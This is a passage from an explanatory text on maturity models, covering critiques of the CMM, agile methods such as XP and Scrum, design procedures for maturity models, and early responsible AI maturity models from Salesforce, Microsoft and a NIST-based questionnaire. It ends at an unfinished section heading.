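The CMM's logic came from manufacturing, so it suits work that is repeated many times, such as making medical devices in a factory. Companies that sold packaged software repeated their work much less, and many of them disliked the CMM. James Bach (1994) gave some of their reasons in *The Immaturity of CMM*. He was a process specialist at one of these companies, Borland, so he was not against processes as such.

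His first objection was that the CMM had no theory behind it. It summarized what some knowledgeable people had learned from experience, so a rival model from other knowledgeable people would deserve just as much trust. The success stories might show only that people achieve more when they work together on a problem, whatever model they use. Nobody had compared the CMM with an alternative under controlled conditions.

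Bach also thought the CMM wrongly credited processes with what skilled people do. Procedures for playing good chess exist, but only computers can use them, and he thought software problems were at least as complex. He warned that a company which imposes a written process often ends up with a simplified official process and a richer one that staff follow in private. If so, appraisers might rate the official process rather than the one staff use.

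Bach's main evidence was companies that should have been failing by the CMM's logic. Microsoft, Apple and Lotus, among others, rarely managed their requirements as formally as level 2 requires, so he placed them at level 1, along with every failed startup. IBM had botched a large project for the Federal Aviation Administration, yet a member of a government audit team told him that the company scored high on maturity.

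These ratings were Bach's guesses or hearsay, and he admitted that he had not reviewed the long document describing the key practices. His criticism was also narrower than his tone suggests. He did not know whether the CMM worked for evaluating contractors, and by 1999 he considered it useful as a list of issues but not as a philosophy of engineering.

### The reply from the SEI's side

In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Bill Curtis answered the charge about theory by explaining that the order of the levels rests on the principle that a process must be repeatable before it can be improved. He compared this to a golf instructor getting a beginner to repeat one swing, however ugly, before correcting it. The comparison works for activities that recur on every project, such as estimating and testing, but less well for design.

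Curtis said the CMM dealt mainly with coordination between talented people, and that the SEI was developing a separate model for recruiting, training and keeping them. He thought disorder wasted talent because experts who rush from crisis to crisis have no time to teach anyone.

Curtis also pointed out that most of the companies in the PC magazines of 1983 and 1984 had disappeared. This weakens Bach's argument, which relies only on companies that succeeded. Suppose 190 of 200 new software companies work at level 1 and 10 per cent of them succeed, while the other ten work at level 3 and 30 per cent of them succeed. Nineteen of the 22 successful companies would then be at level 1, even though a company at level 3 was three times as likely to succeed. Curtis had no failure rates by level either, so his point shows only that successful companies alone can't tell us whether a higher level improves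 the chance of success.

Curtis's answer about IBM is less convincing. Company officials had admitted bypassing many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. The processes may therefore not be to blame, but the admission casts doubt on the rating, because a high level should mean that staff keep to the process under this kind of pressure. Curtis likewise blamed failed improvement programmes on poor execution or weak support from executives. He may have been right, but if successes are credited to the CMM and failures are blamed only on the people who applied it, no evidence could count against the model.

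Curtis accepted one limit, which was that nobody had meant the CMM for startups working out of a garage or for laboratories doing advanced research. He said it was for established organizations whose customers expect reliable products on the announced date. But Microsoft and Apple were established organizations by 1994, so he answered only part of Bach's objection.

### Short cycles and few documents

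In 2001 a group of programmers published the Agile Manifesto, which ranks working software above comprehensive documentation and responding to change above following a plan. In Extreme Programming (XP), one agile method, a team of usually fewer than ten people works in one place with a customer, who chooses which features to build next from a pool of short descriptions called stories. The team releases a new version about every two weeks. Programmers work in pairs, write each test before the code it checks, and keep restructuring the program to simplify it. They typically throw design documents away once the code exists.

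An appraiser who expects a detailed plan for the whole project and a file of approved designs will find neither in an XP project. The underlying disagreement is about how much late changes cost. Detailed planning is worthwhile if they are expensive, whereas XP relies on modern programming technology to keep them cheap.

Mark Paulk (2001), in *Extreme Programming from a CMM Perspective*, argued that the two were compatible. Paulk, who had led the work on version 1.1 of the CMM, compared XP with each of its 18 key process areas:

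| Coverage by XP | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking | Product engineering; intergroup coordination; peer reviews | None |
| Partly | Quality assurance; configuration management | Process focus; process definition | Defect prevention |
| Not at all | Subcontract management | Training program; integrated software management | The other four |

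A company that did only what XP prescribes would probably be at level 1, because XP only partly covers quality assurance and configuration management. XP also largely lacks the supporting practices that keep a process going, such as policies and oversight by senior managers. Paulk warns that a team that ignored these practices would fail every area, including those in the top row. XP programmers hold one another to the team's standards, which he thinks can work extremely well in a small team. But if a manager pushes the whole team to finish early, everyone feels the same pressure, and there may be no outsider to object.

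Kähkönen and Abrahamsson (2004), in *Achieving CMMI Level 2 with Enhanced Extreme Programming Approach*, assessed a real project and similarly concluded that a method based on XP could reach level 2, but that XP alone was not enough.

Paulk would probably not use XP as published for life-critical systems. Some of these systems must finish every task within a fixed time, and engineers use mathematical analysis to show that they will. If programmers then restructure the code, the engineers have to repeat the analysis, which takes a lot of work even if the code itself is easy to change.

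### Matching the method to the project

Other researchers tried to match methods to projects. Slides from the USC Center for Software Engineering (2002), where Barry Boehm worked, arrange methods by how much planning they involve, from hackers at one end to an "ironbound contract" at the other, with XP next to the hackers. Heavily planned methods suit larger teams, stable requirements and products that need high assurance. In 2003 Boehm and Richard Turner suggested assessing each project's risks to decide how to balance agile and heavily planned methods.

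The SEI argued for combining the two approaches in a 2008 report, *CMMI or Agile: Why Not Embrace Both!* In *CMMI & Agile*, a slide presentation of the report, Konrad and McGraw (2008) acknowledge that agile methods arose partly as a backlash against misuse of the CMM and CMMI, including "level mania." For a small team with a committed customer and little to lose from failure, they recommend agile methods for building the product and CMMI for the surrounding organization. For large, complex projects, they recommend agile methods that have worked at that scale, plus CMMI's systems engineering practices, such as risk management.

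The slides also contain a survey result that rather suits the agile side. The SEI had compared projects' engineering practices with their performance, using a measure of association called gamma:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of projects in which the one with the stronger practice performed better, and D is the number in which it performed worse. Gamma was 0.40 for architecture, so the project with the stronger practice did better in 70 per cent of those pairs. For project planning it was 0.13, or about 57 per cent of pairs, and for monitoring and control it was −0.13. Managers may watch troubled projects more closely, which could explain the negative figure. Still, planning and tracking are among the first practices the CMM requires, while most of the areas with stronger associations are at level 3.

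Konrad and McGraw associate CMMI with work in which failure can be very expensive, and agile methods with fields such as web design and games, where failure is usually cheap. This division leaves out projects in which requirements are unclear and failure is expensive. Such a project needs short cycles to discover what the product should do, but a mistake in any cycle could be serious.

### Scrum at level 5

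Systematic, a Danish company that develops software for defence and healthcare, among other fields, reached CMMI level 5 in November 2005. The next year it adopted Scrum, an agile method in which a team takes work from a prioritized list and completes it in short cycles called sprints. In a paper first presented in 2007, Sutherland, Jakobsen and Johnson (2014), in *Scrum and CMMI Level 5*, compare the effort a project takes, setting a company at level 1 to 100:

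| Type of effort | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 5 with Scrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Rework | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Process | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 35 |

The evidence behind the last column is thin. The halving of effort applies to large projects, and Jeff Sutherland and colleagues call it an early result. Two small Scrum projects only matched the company's usual productivity for projects of their size. Systematic also measured productivity in lines of code per hour, an odd measure for agile methods, which encourage programmers to write as little code as possible. In other projects, early testing cut the defects found in the final test by 40 per cent, but the teams may just have found those defects sooner. Sutherland and his two colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because he co-created Scrum, Carsten Jakobsen worked for Systematic, and Kent Johnson worked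 for a firm called AgileDigm.

In a follow-up, *Scrum and CMMI*, Jakobsen and Sutherland (2014) report that two projects in 2008 were 140 and 360 per cent more productive than the company's average. They had singled these projects out as unusually good, and they trust the figures less than their others because the company had just begun using a new measure of program size.

The more useful part of the follow-up describes how these teams worked. Whenever a combined version of the program failed its automatic checks, the company recorded how many working hours passed before someone fixed it. On one project the average was 1.6 hours, and the control chart's upper limit was 7. When a repair took longer than the limit, the team looked for a special cause. One was a full disk, and another was that the person with the right skill was away for two days, much like the payroll team's absent tax specialist.

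The teams also divided the estimated working days for each story by the days it took. A story estimated at three days that took nine scored 33 per cent. The average rose from about 30 to 59 per cent, mainly because the teams began to refuse work that nobody had prepared properly.

So statistical control, which the CMM reserved for level 4, can work inside an agile project. But the teams applied it to small operations that recur often and left the content of the product open to change.

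### When the goal itself is unknown

Systematic's customers had at least a rough idea of what they wanted, but a research team may not know whether what it wants is possible. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) describe machine-learning projects as bets, because a team has to explore the data, build a model and test it before it knows whether the approach works. They developed their framework through interviews, workshops and surveys with companies, public agencies and research institutes, mostly in Sweden.

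To rate an organization's starting point, they use Microsoft's maturity scale for machine-learning operations, meaning the work of training, releasing and monitoring models:

| Level | What the organization has automated |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; staff train and release models by hand and do not track how well they perform |
| 1 | Building and testing the ordinary application code, but not training |
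| 2 | Training, with central records and reproducible results |
| 3 | Release, with a record that connects each model in use to its training |
| 4 | Retraining and improving models that are already in use |

The scale resembles the CMM's, but its levels measure automation, so an organization could reach level 4 while automatically retraining a model that nobody needs. The top level is also not always desirable. Continuous retraining suits a shop's sales forecasts, but if a model could do serious harm, people may want to examine each new version before anyone uses it.

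Some of what Jönsson and colleagues saw supports Bach, though they do not test whether organizations at higher levels get better results. Less mature organizations often got quick results from a single application but struggled to expand, while highly centralized ones could invest heavily in frameworks and governance yet produce little of value. For organizations at level 0, they advise small trial projects and warn against too much engineering.

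Suppose a research team tests 20 ideas a year for making a model more accurate, and each idea has an independent 10 per cent chance of working. The team can expect two successes a year on average, but it has a 12 per cent chance of none and a 13 per cent chance of four or more. Even if it learns to finish every experiment in two weeks, the number of successes will vary just as much, because the variation comes from the ideas.

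A repeatable process can make the team's conclusions more trustworthy. The team can record the data, code and settings behind every experiment, keep test data out of the training data, and give every model the same tests under the same conditions. Suppose good ideas always pass a test and useless ones pass 5 per cent of the time. The 18 useless ideas will then produce 0.9 false successes on average, so nearly a third of the apparent successes will be false. If the team repeats each promising test on fresh data, and the errors are independent, that share falls to about 2 per cent. The team makes the same number of discoveries but wastes much less time on false ones.

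The abilities of a new model are harder to control. A developer can ensure that staff run a fixed set of tests before every release and that a named person reads the results, but it cannot know the scores before it has a model to test, and the tests cover only the abilities someone thought to include. Harter and colleagues found that maturity helped much less during development when requirements were ambiguous, and nobody can completely specify what a general-purpose model will be able to do. Teams also tend to measure what is easy. A review cited by Jönsson and colleagues found that most monitoring of models in use tracks technical matters such as speed and accuracy, with less attention to fairness and privacy.

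Jönsson and colleagues want teams to state the intended benefit, the early measurements and the safety limits before building anything, and to set a threshold for each move from trial to wider release. An appraiser could check dated records to see whether a team kept to its thresholds, even if nobody could have predicted the results. But the thresholds are provisional, since the team learns what matters only once people use the system. If a team changed a threshold, the appraiser would have to judge whether it had learned something or had only made the threshold easier to meet.

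## How scholars judged the design of maturity models, 1984 to 2023

Microsoft's scale for machine learning is one of hundreds of models that apply the CMM's form to other kinds of work. In 1984, before the CMM existed, researchers in information systems, the field that studies how organizations use computers, were already asking whether a similar sequence, Nolan's stages, described anything real.

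Nolan's model implied that anyone who knew a company's present stage could predict the next one, because companies pass through the stages in a fixed order. Izak Benbasat and three colleagues found only weak support for this idea in the evidence then available. In the same journal, John King and Kenneth Kraemer attacked the model's assumptions. According to *Maturity Models Development in IS Research* (Lasrado, Vatrapu and Andersen, 2015), they thought it lacked evidence, made factual mistakes about how organizations develop, and was too simple to be useful. *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?* (Pöppelbuß and Röglinger, 2011) reports that King and Kraemer wanted researchers to study what drives change, rather than steps towards a predefined end.

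It is hard to test whether companies move through stages in a fixed order with a survey taken at one date. If 40 companies are at stage 1, 30 at stage 2 and 10 at stage 4, they may all be climbing at different speeds, or each may have stayed where it started. Researchers can tell the difference only by following the same companies for years, and few have done so. Later findings on Nolan's model conflicted, but it lost little popularity.

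### Borrowed ladders

Academic publications on maturity models rose from 20 in 1994 to 115 in 2008. *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (Pöppelbuß, Niehaves and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 76 articles that leading information systems journals and conferences had published between 1996 and 2010. Thirty-five proposed a new model. Of the 76, 29 built on the CMM, eight on Nolan's stages and seven on CMMI, while hardly any drew on a theory of how organizations change. Pöppelbuß and colleagues complain that designers used an accepted model as a blueprint and filled it with content from another field, "appropriate or not".

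Lasrado and colleagues came to much the same view four years later. They found "rampant re-use" of the structures of Nolan, Crosby and the CMM, and based their recommendations on 34 publications.

The reviewers differ widely on how much evidence supports new models. Pöppelbuß and colleagues found that 26 of the 35 new models had at least some empirical basis. Lasrado and colleagues cite a review by Roy Wendler in which only seven of 105 models had used empirical methods for development or validation. The samples differed, and the standards probably did too, since Pöppelbuß and colleagues counted a paper as partly empirical if it added one case study to a model the researcher had thought up. A case study can show that a company can use a model, but not that the model's levels are right.

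Mettler and Ballester (2021), in *Maturity Models in Information Systems*, collected 129 articles from 1988 to 2018. Of these, 123 proposed or evaluated particular models, and only four gave guidance on how to design and evaluate one. They also cite other researchers who found 33 models for improving software and 25 for digital maturity, which is how far a company has reorganized itself around digital technology.

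### Procedures for designers

The best-known attempts to make the design of maturity models more systematic began in 2005, when Tonia de Bruin and three colleagues published a procedure with six phases: scope, design, populate, test, deploy and maintain. Someone building a model of how hospitals protect patient records would first decide which hospitals it covers and who will use it. In the design phase, they would choose its structure, including whether hospitals will assess themselves and who will answer the questions. To populate the model, they might use the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. Testing should show whether the model measures what it is meant to measure, gives repeatable results and works in other hospitals. The designer then releases the model and keeps it up to date.

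De Bruin's group also distinguished two ways to design a maturity model. In a new field, where nobody yet knows what maturity looks like, designers define the levels first and then look for measures to fit them. In an established field, they can start with the measures and derive the levels from them.

Jörg Becker, Ralf Knackstedt and Jens Pöppelbuß followed in 2009 with requirements taken from design science, a kind of research in which people build a tool for a practical problem and judge it by how well it works. Mettler and Ballester list eight. Designers should define the problem, compare existing models, show that someone needs a new one, combine several research methods, work in repeated rounds, evaluate the result, document how they reached it, and present it in a form that suits its users. Becker and his colleagues turned these requirements into a procedure:

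1. Define the problem and the intended users.
2. Compare the models that already exist.
3. Choose a strategy, such as designing a new model, improving or merging old ones, or transferring a structure from another field.
4. Build the model in rounds, designing and testing one part at a time.
5. Plan how the model will reach its users and how to evaluate it.
6. Produce the manual, questionnaire or software.
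7. Check whether the model brings the intended benefits in use.
8. Withdraw it if it does not.

Step 3 allows a designer to borrow the CMM's five levels if there is a reason to. The last two steps are harder to meet, because the designer has to say beforehand what would count as failure.

Mettler (2011), in *Maturity assessment models*, adds decisions that these procedures leave rather open. One is whether the thing meant to mature is a process, an object such as a piece of technology, or people's abilities. A company that wants to record its customers' requirements better can give sales staff a laptop to use at the customer's site, which improves only the technology. If it replaces loose documents with a customer-management system, it improves the process too. It improves all three only if it also trains the staff to collect requirements in a standard way. A model that rates only processes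 could miss the training. Mettler and Ballester make the same point with an apple, whose ripeness one would judge by its sugar rather than by the quality of the ripening process.

A maturity model's usefulness also depends on when it is designed. While a practice is new, competing approaches coexist and nobody knows which will win, so the upper levels of a model are speculation. Once a standard approach has emerged, the levels are clear, but most organizations have already adopted it and the advice sounds obvious. Managers therefore want a model most while the practice is new, when researchers are least able to validate one. Mettler sees a similar trade-off in how demanding the levels should be. Of the organizations assessed against the CMM between 1987 and 1994, 73 per cent were at level 1, so the scale did little to distinguish between most of them.

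Designers must also decide what the model should improve. Cost, speed, quality and safety can conflict, and Mettler and Ballester find that many designers never say which one they mean. Many also set no rule for when to stop revising, so they can stop when the experts they consulted seem satisfied.

### Describing, prescribing and comparing

What a model has to supply depends on its use. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger distinguish three purposes:

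| Purpose | What the user wants to know | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Where does the organization stand? | Criteria for each level that different assessors can check in the same way, and a procedure for applying them |
| Prescriptive | What should it do next? | All of the above, plus improvement measures for each level and a method of choosing among them |
| Comparative | How does it compare with others? | A public standard, wide adoption, data from many organizations and independent assessors |

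Whatever a model's purpose, its designers should also define maturity, explain why one level leads to the next, state when the model applies, and report how far it has been validated. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger give no checklist for models meant to compare organizations, because the requirements for comparison depend largely on factors designers don't control. People can use a new model to describe an organization as soon as it is published, but they can't yet tell whether a score of 3 is good by industry standards.

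The method of choosing is the most demanding item in the table. If a large customer insists on level 3, the payroll company has to find the most valuable set of changes that reaches level 3. If nobody insists, it should make whichever changes are worth most, even if its level stays the same. A model that only lists the practices of the next level does not distinguish between these two cases.

Pöppelbuß and Röglinger tried their checklist on three popular models for managing business processes, one documented in 496 pages and another in 17 pages of the *Harvard Business Review*. The models mostly met the basic requirements, though none stated the conditions under which it applies. Two supplied full assessment criteria. All three claimed to be prescriptive, but none gave much help in choosing improvements. In the shortest, users colour the cells of a grid by how true each statement is of their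 company, then work on the red ones first. Three models are a small sample, and the checklist comes only from earlier literature, but the result fits a wider pattern. Thordsen and Bick (2023), in *A decade of digital maturity models*, examined 64 publications from 2011 to 2022 and found concrete actions or guidelines for reaching a higher level in only 23.

### Whether designers follow the procedures

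In *Do Procedure Models Actually Guide Maturity Model Design?* (2023), Felch examined whether researchers had used this guidance. She found 517 articles that cited at least one of five published procedures, including those of de Bruin and Becker. Only 109 of the articles, or 21 per cent, had applied one. Most of the citations supported some other point, such as the general purpose of maturity models.

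The 21 per cent is a poor measure of what designers did, since many of the 517 articles were not about building a model. Samples of models are more informative. Felch examined 24 for digitalization and Industry 4.0, the use of connected digital technology in manufacturing. Five had been designed with one of the procedures, and no general design method was named for the other 19. She and a colleague had earlier found that only two of 25 articles presenting maturity models for business processes referred to such a procedure.

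Mettler and Ballester suspect that even some who cite the guidelines do so mainly to make their work look rigorous, since they do not explain how they met each guideline. Felch suggests that designers may keep quiet about their methods because an explicit method is easier to criticize.

One of the five models that did follow a procedure was Felch's own, which she and Björn Asdecker published in 2018 to rate how manufacturers deliver goods to customers. It won a commendation from its publisher, and other researchers cited it more than 100 times. Felch nevertheless criticizes it in her 2025 dissertation, *Rethinking Business Process Maturity Models*, because no evidence showed that companies develop along the path it lays out, and because she and Asdecker had not chosen its contents by looking at what affects business performance.

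### Missing theory and arbitrary levels

Critics say most maturity models have no theory to explain why an organization should move from one level to the next. For digital maturity models, Thordsen and Bick adopt the design science reply that a tool can be useful before anyone has a full theory of why it works, and that using it may lead to new theories. Mettler takes a middle position, arguing that a model for a new field can only be a tool, while one for a settled field could meet the requirements of a theory.

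This is a reasonable defence, but a designer who says that a model should be judged by its effects needs to provide evidence that it is useful.

The levels are often arbitrary. Lasrado and colleagues describe a model for innovation with social media that divides the scale into five equal parts, with the first level running from 1 to 20 per cent. The method of combining several ratings into one is just as open to choice, and it can determine whether the same company counts as a beginner or as fairly advanced. A company that rates 5, 5 and 1 on three dimensions has an average of 3.7, but a gating rule like the CMM's would put it at level 1. Other designers choose the level whose typical profile is closest to the company's answers. If the typical company at each level has that level's number on every dimension, the squared differences add up to 12 for level 3, 11 for level 4 and 16 for level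 5, so this company would be at level 4.

Some researchers derive the levels from data instead, using a method named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It places organizations and practices on one scale:

P(organization has the practice) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here a is the organization's ability and d is the difficulty of the practice. If the two are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it is 73 per cent. Researchers estimate the difficulties from survey answers, then group practices of similar difficulty into levels. Lasrado and colleagues found several models built this way, including some for business intelligence, the analysis of company data to support decisions.

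This is a clear improvement on equal slices, but it measures difficulty by rarity. A practice ranks at the top if few organizations have it and most of those are advanced. The practice may be valuable and hard to do, or it may be an expensive fashion that well-run companies can afford to try first. Researchers cannot tell which from survey answers about practices unless they also have data on results.

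### Whether higher scores mean better results

Eric Sucky, who supervised Felch's dissertation, writes in its preface that no empirical evidence yet shows that using such a model improves a company's results. That is too strong a claim about maturity models in general, because studies have linked CMM levels to budgets and defects. Thordsen and Bick call the relationship between process maturity and performance well researched. But evidence for the CMM does not apply to a model that shares only its five levels.

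There is little evidence linking digital maturity to performance. Nine of the 64 publications offered any, and at least five of those came from consultancies. One consultancy report compared 184 listed companies and found those at the top level 26 per cent more profitable than their industry competitors. Another surveyed 1,039 marketing managers and found companies at the top level almost three times as likely as those at the bottom to report double-digit revenue growth. Thordsen and Bick could not check either result because the methods were not transparent. An academic study of 346 small Brazilian firms had more transparent methods and found that digital maturity was associated with revenue (p = 0.009), though its results may not apply to larger firms or other countries.

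As with the CMM studies, none of these associations shows which way the influence runs. The design of some models also makes an association more likely. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger note that business process management models sometimes include performance as a dimension of maturity. A company that performs well would then score higher for that reason alone.

Supporters also argue that an assessment gets executives to discuss their organization in a structured way and commits them to change, and that a practical tool can do this without being perfect. That seems plausible, and it would justify a rough model for internal use. However, Bach's objection to the CMM's success stories applies here too, since a good workshop without any levels might do the same. Mettler and Ballester also complain that evaluators usually ask practitioners what they expect from a model, which is much easier to find out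 than what the model did.

### One path for everyone

King and Kraemer's objection to a fixed path has lasted longest. Lasrado and colleagues say maturity models are missing equifinality, the idea that organizations can reach the same result from different starting points and by different routes. They propose methods for finding combinations of conditions associated with success, instead of assuming that every step helps every organization. Other researchers have suggested models with several paths, depending on a company's size, industry or goals.

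However, more flexible paths make companies harder to compare. If a small company and a large one follow different paths, a buyer learns little from the fact that both are at level 3. Flexible paths are therefore more useful for improvement than for choosing a supplier.

Thordsen and Bick reply that organizations do seem to pass through similar stages in a similar order as they mature digitally. They also observe that designers take the number and names of their stages from the CMM, so part of that similarity may come from the models. When designers copy one another, agreement among their models is not independent evidence of how companies develop.

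Organizations can also become less mature. Mettler and Ballester argue that what counts as mature may change over time, and they advise designers to consider setting an expiry date for the model.

### Questions to put to any maturity model

1. What is supposed to mature: a process, a technology or people's abilities?
2. Which result should improve, and for whom?
3. Is the score meant to describe, prescribe or compare, and does the model supply what that purpose needs?
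4. Where did the levels come from, and what evidence supports their order?
5. How do the answers become a score, and would another reasonable rule change it?
6. Would a second, independent team give the same score?
7. Has anyone without a stake in the model compared scores with later results?
8. Can an organization get credit for reaching the same result by another route?
9. What finding would lead the designers to revise the model or withdraw it?

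## The first responsible AI maturity models, 2021 to 2025

By 2021 almost every company with an AI ethics team had published a list of principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The lists were similar and gave engineers little guidance on what to do differently. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, cite an analysis of what large companies reported in 2022. About 76 per cent reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy, but only 9 per cent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 per cent reported keeping a log of incidents. Some companies may have kept such records without reporting them, but the gap between commitments and reported practice is wide. Maturity models were meant to close this gap by setting out a sequence of practices that managers could plan and budget for.

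Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, published one of the first. Baxter (2021), in *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, warned that a company which simply put generic principles on its website would be doing little more than "ethics washing", meaning that it would look ethical without changing much. Kathy Baxter worked in the company's ethical AI practice, and her model has four stages:

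| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc | A few employees ask whether the company should build something, and review the work of teams that are willing |
| Organized and repeatable | Executives support the work; the company agrees on principles, forms a team, trains staff and adds ethics reviews, often late in development |
| Managed and sustainable | Reviews take place throughout development, and staff test for bias and track measurements, including after release |
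| Optimized and innovative | Product plans set aside time to fix old ethical problems, and poor results can block a launch |

The names closely follow the CMM's repeatable, managed and optimizing levels, but some of the advice is more specific to AI. Baxter uses "ethical debt" for problems that a company leaves in a product at release. These can cost more to fix than ordinary faults in code, because the company may have to find new data and retrain the model. She also wants product reviewers to have no launch or revenue targets, so that they lose nothing by objecting.

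Baxter advised against letting one or even a few measurements decide whether to launch, because people can manipulate them. A face recognition system could also have the same error rate for every group in laboratory tests and still harm some groups more than others, since a false match may be more dangerous for an innocent black man than for an innocent white woman.

Salesforce called the model a "descriptive analysis" of how ethical practices start and develop. The company based it on its own experience and on conversations with other large American technology firms. The model has no questionnaire, scoring rule or assessors, so two readers could easily place the same company at different stages.

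### Microsoft's 24 dimensions

Microsoft's researchers thought the available checklists and toolkits mostly helped individual practitioners and did not give organizations an overall plan. In *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) report finding no maturity model specific to responsible AI, although Salesforce's model had appeared in 2021.

They followed the published design procedures, including those of de Bruin and Becker, which few designers seem to use. In 47 interviews they asked specialists and practitioners to describe more and less mature work they had seen, and drafted the dimensions from the answers. Then 56 experts inside Microsoft helped to define the levels, in 23 focus groups and 17 further interviews. About 90 people took part in all, and the result has 24 dimensions in three groups:

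| Group | Dimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational foundations | 5 | Leadership and culture; policy; tools |
| Team approach | 10 | How early teams consider risks; collaboration within teams |
| Responsible AI practice | 9 | Identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring risks; AI security |

The practice group depends on the other two. A team can hardly measure risks well if managers give it no time to do so.

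Each dimension has five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading. Suppose the payroll company releases an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about their pay. At level 1 of "identifying risks", its programmers do not know what would count as a risk, and a journalist or an auditor has to tell them that the assistant misleads part-time workers. At level 4, they investigate systematically and listen to those affected, but struggle to decide which risks matter most. At level 5, they have a written plan for finding such problems, consult the workers affected, and weigh harms against benefits using data. They review the assessment at least once a year, whenever someone proposes a new use, and before each new stage of release.

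An assessor could check some of this, such as the date of the last review, but "deep engagement" with the people affected is much more open to interpretation.

The levels are the considered opinions of the people consulted, and Vorvoreanu and colleagues did not compare the levels with harm to users. They worked in a group that studies user experience (how people use and understand products), which also seems to have influenced the design. Two of the 24 dimensions concern user-experience staff, and a team that considers risks early but brings in these staff late cannot rise above level 3 for timing. Involving them early may be good advice, but lawyers or security engineers would probably have built a different model.

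Vorvoreanu and colleagues describe the model as a map for guidance, not a tool for punishing anyone. They present Level 5 as an aspiration that may not suit every organization, and expect most to start near the bottom. Within each dimension, a team should satisfy every criterion of one level before claiming the next. But they advise against calculating an overall score, because top marks for tools matter less than top marks for leadership. The steps between levels are also unequal, and the lower ones often take more work. They do allow an organization to average different teams' ratings on the same dimension.

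They want leaders and teams to rate the organization separately and to treat disagreement as a sign that something needs work. This makes poor agreement between assessors useful, but only to an organization that wants to improve. On its website, Microsoft recommends workshops in which staff choose a few dimensions to work on for, say, the next six months, set a target level for each, and list what they must do to reach it.

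The peer-reviewed successor, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), has a more modest title. It keeps the 24 dimensions and draws on the same 90 experts, but calls the result a framework and "an initial step towards a RAI maturity model". This description seems fairer because the interviews are better evidence of which factors matter to practitioners than of the order in which organizations should tackle them.

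### A model built on the NIST framework

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. For the payroll company's assistant, they would look roughly like this:

- **Map:** work out what the assistant is for, who relies on it and how it could harm them.
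- **Measure:** test how often it gives wrong answers, and to whom.
- **Manage:** fix the worst problems, plan for failures and withdraw the assistant if necessary.
- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibilities and train staff across the company.

Each function in the NIST framework has categories and subcategories. One subcategory under "measure", for example, is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The framework has no maturity levels, and NIST did not intend organizations to use it to assess how far they had progressed.

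Dotan and colleagues, who built their own maturity model, thought earlier models assumed that every company would develop like a large corporation. In Microsoft's model, senior leaders commit late, but in a small firm the founder often starts the work. In Salesforce's model, policy comes before most of the practice, but one startup told the researchers that it already had ethical processes and feared a low score because it had not written them down as company policy. The objection to a single path was an old one, but Dotan and colleagues added the political point that technology companies were defining good governance while also lobbying over how governments should regulate them.

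Their questionnaire has 60 statements, grouped under nine topics, that together cover all of NIST's subcategories. The statements describe checkable actions, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system", rather than making claims such as "Our AI systems are fair". An evaluator can rate all 60 statements or only the nine topics, either for each AI system or for the whole company. Evaluators skip statements that do not yet apply, such as those on monitoring if the product has not been released.

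The evaluator judges each statement or topic as low, medium or high on three criteria:

- **Coverage:** how many of the relevant activities the company carries out.
- **Robustness:** whether the work is regular, systematic, adaptable and properly funded, with trained staff and the involvement of senior managers and the main business units.
- **Input diversity:** how far the company draws on different people inside and outside it.

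A low rating counts as one point, a medium as two and a high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1, 4 or 5 points give a 2, 6 or 7 give a 3, 8 give a 4, and 9 give a 5. Strength on one criterion can therefore make up for weakness on another. A company that examines only one type of harm, but very thoroughly and with plenty of outside advice, gets 7 points and scores 3. A company rated medium on everything gets 6 points and also scores 3.

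Evaluators must give their evidence, which can be a document or their own knowledge of the company. They must also distinguish evidence that a company does not do something from a lack of evidence. This improves on the yes-or-no questionnaire of 1987 because a reader can see why a company got its score and can disagree with it.

Dotan and colleagues demonstrated the method on the topic of measuring risk, using one public document from each of two companies. Duolingo, which makes a language app, scored 3 because its 18-page standard for its English test rated high on coverage, medium on robustness and low on input diversity. OpenAI scored 1 because its 1,200-word statement on its approach to safety rated low on all three. They left out OpenAI's detailed 27-page framework for catastrophic risks, although they thought it planned for a high degree of robustness in that one area. The example shows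 how much a score depends on the choice of evidence, and neither score measures whether staff followed the documents.

The scores can then be averaged by function or by subject, such as privacy or fairness. Averages by function show which kinds of work a company neglects. A company strong on "govern" but weak on the other functions may be writing policies that nobody carries out, while one strong on "govern" and "manage" but weak on "map" and "measure" may be acting on risks it does not understand. Averages by subject can show that a company that advertises its work on privacy is ignoring fairness.

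Dotan and colleagues write that private companies' efforts are sporadic at best, and at worst risk becoming a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes" over harmful practices. They admit their model could contribute to this. It rates what a company does, not how much harm its systems cause, so a company could game its score and still treat people badly. They hope a voluntary framework will create less pressure to cheat than a legal requirement. But the history of the CMM showed that being voluntary offers little protection once customers start asking for scores.

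They also expect evaluators to differ widely in what they accept as evidence and how they rate it. They call this subjectivity "a feature, not a bug", because the aim is to explain a judgement, not to produce an objective number. A company can learn from a well-argued judgement, but it is much less useful to a buyer comparing two suppliers that different evaluators have scored. In July 2024 IEEE-USA, an association of American engineers, published the model for a wider audience as *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*.

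### Models for members and customers

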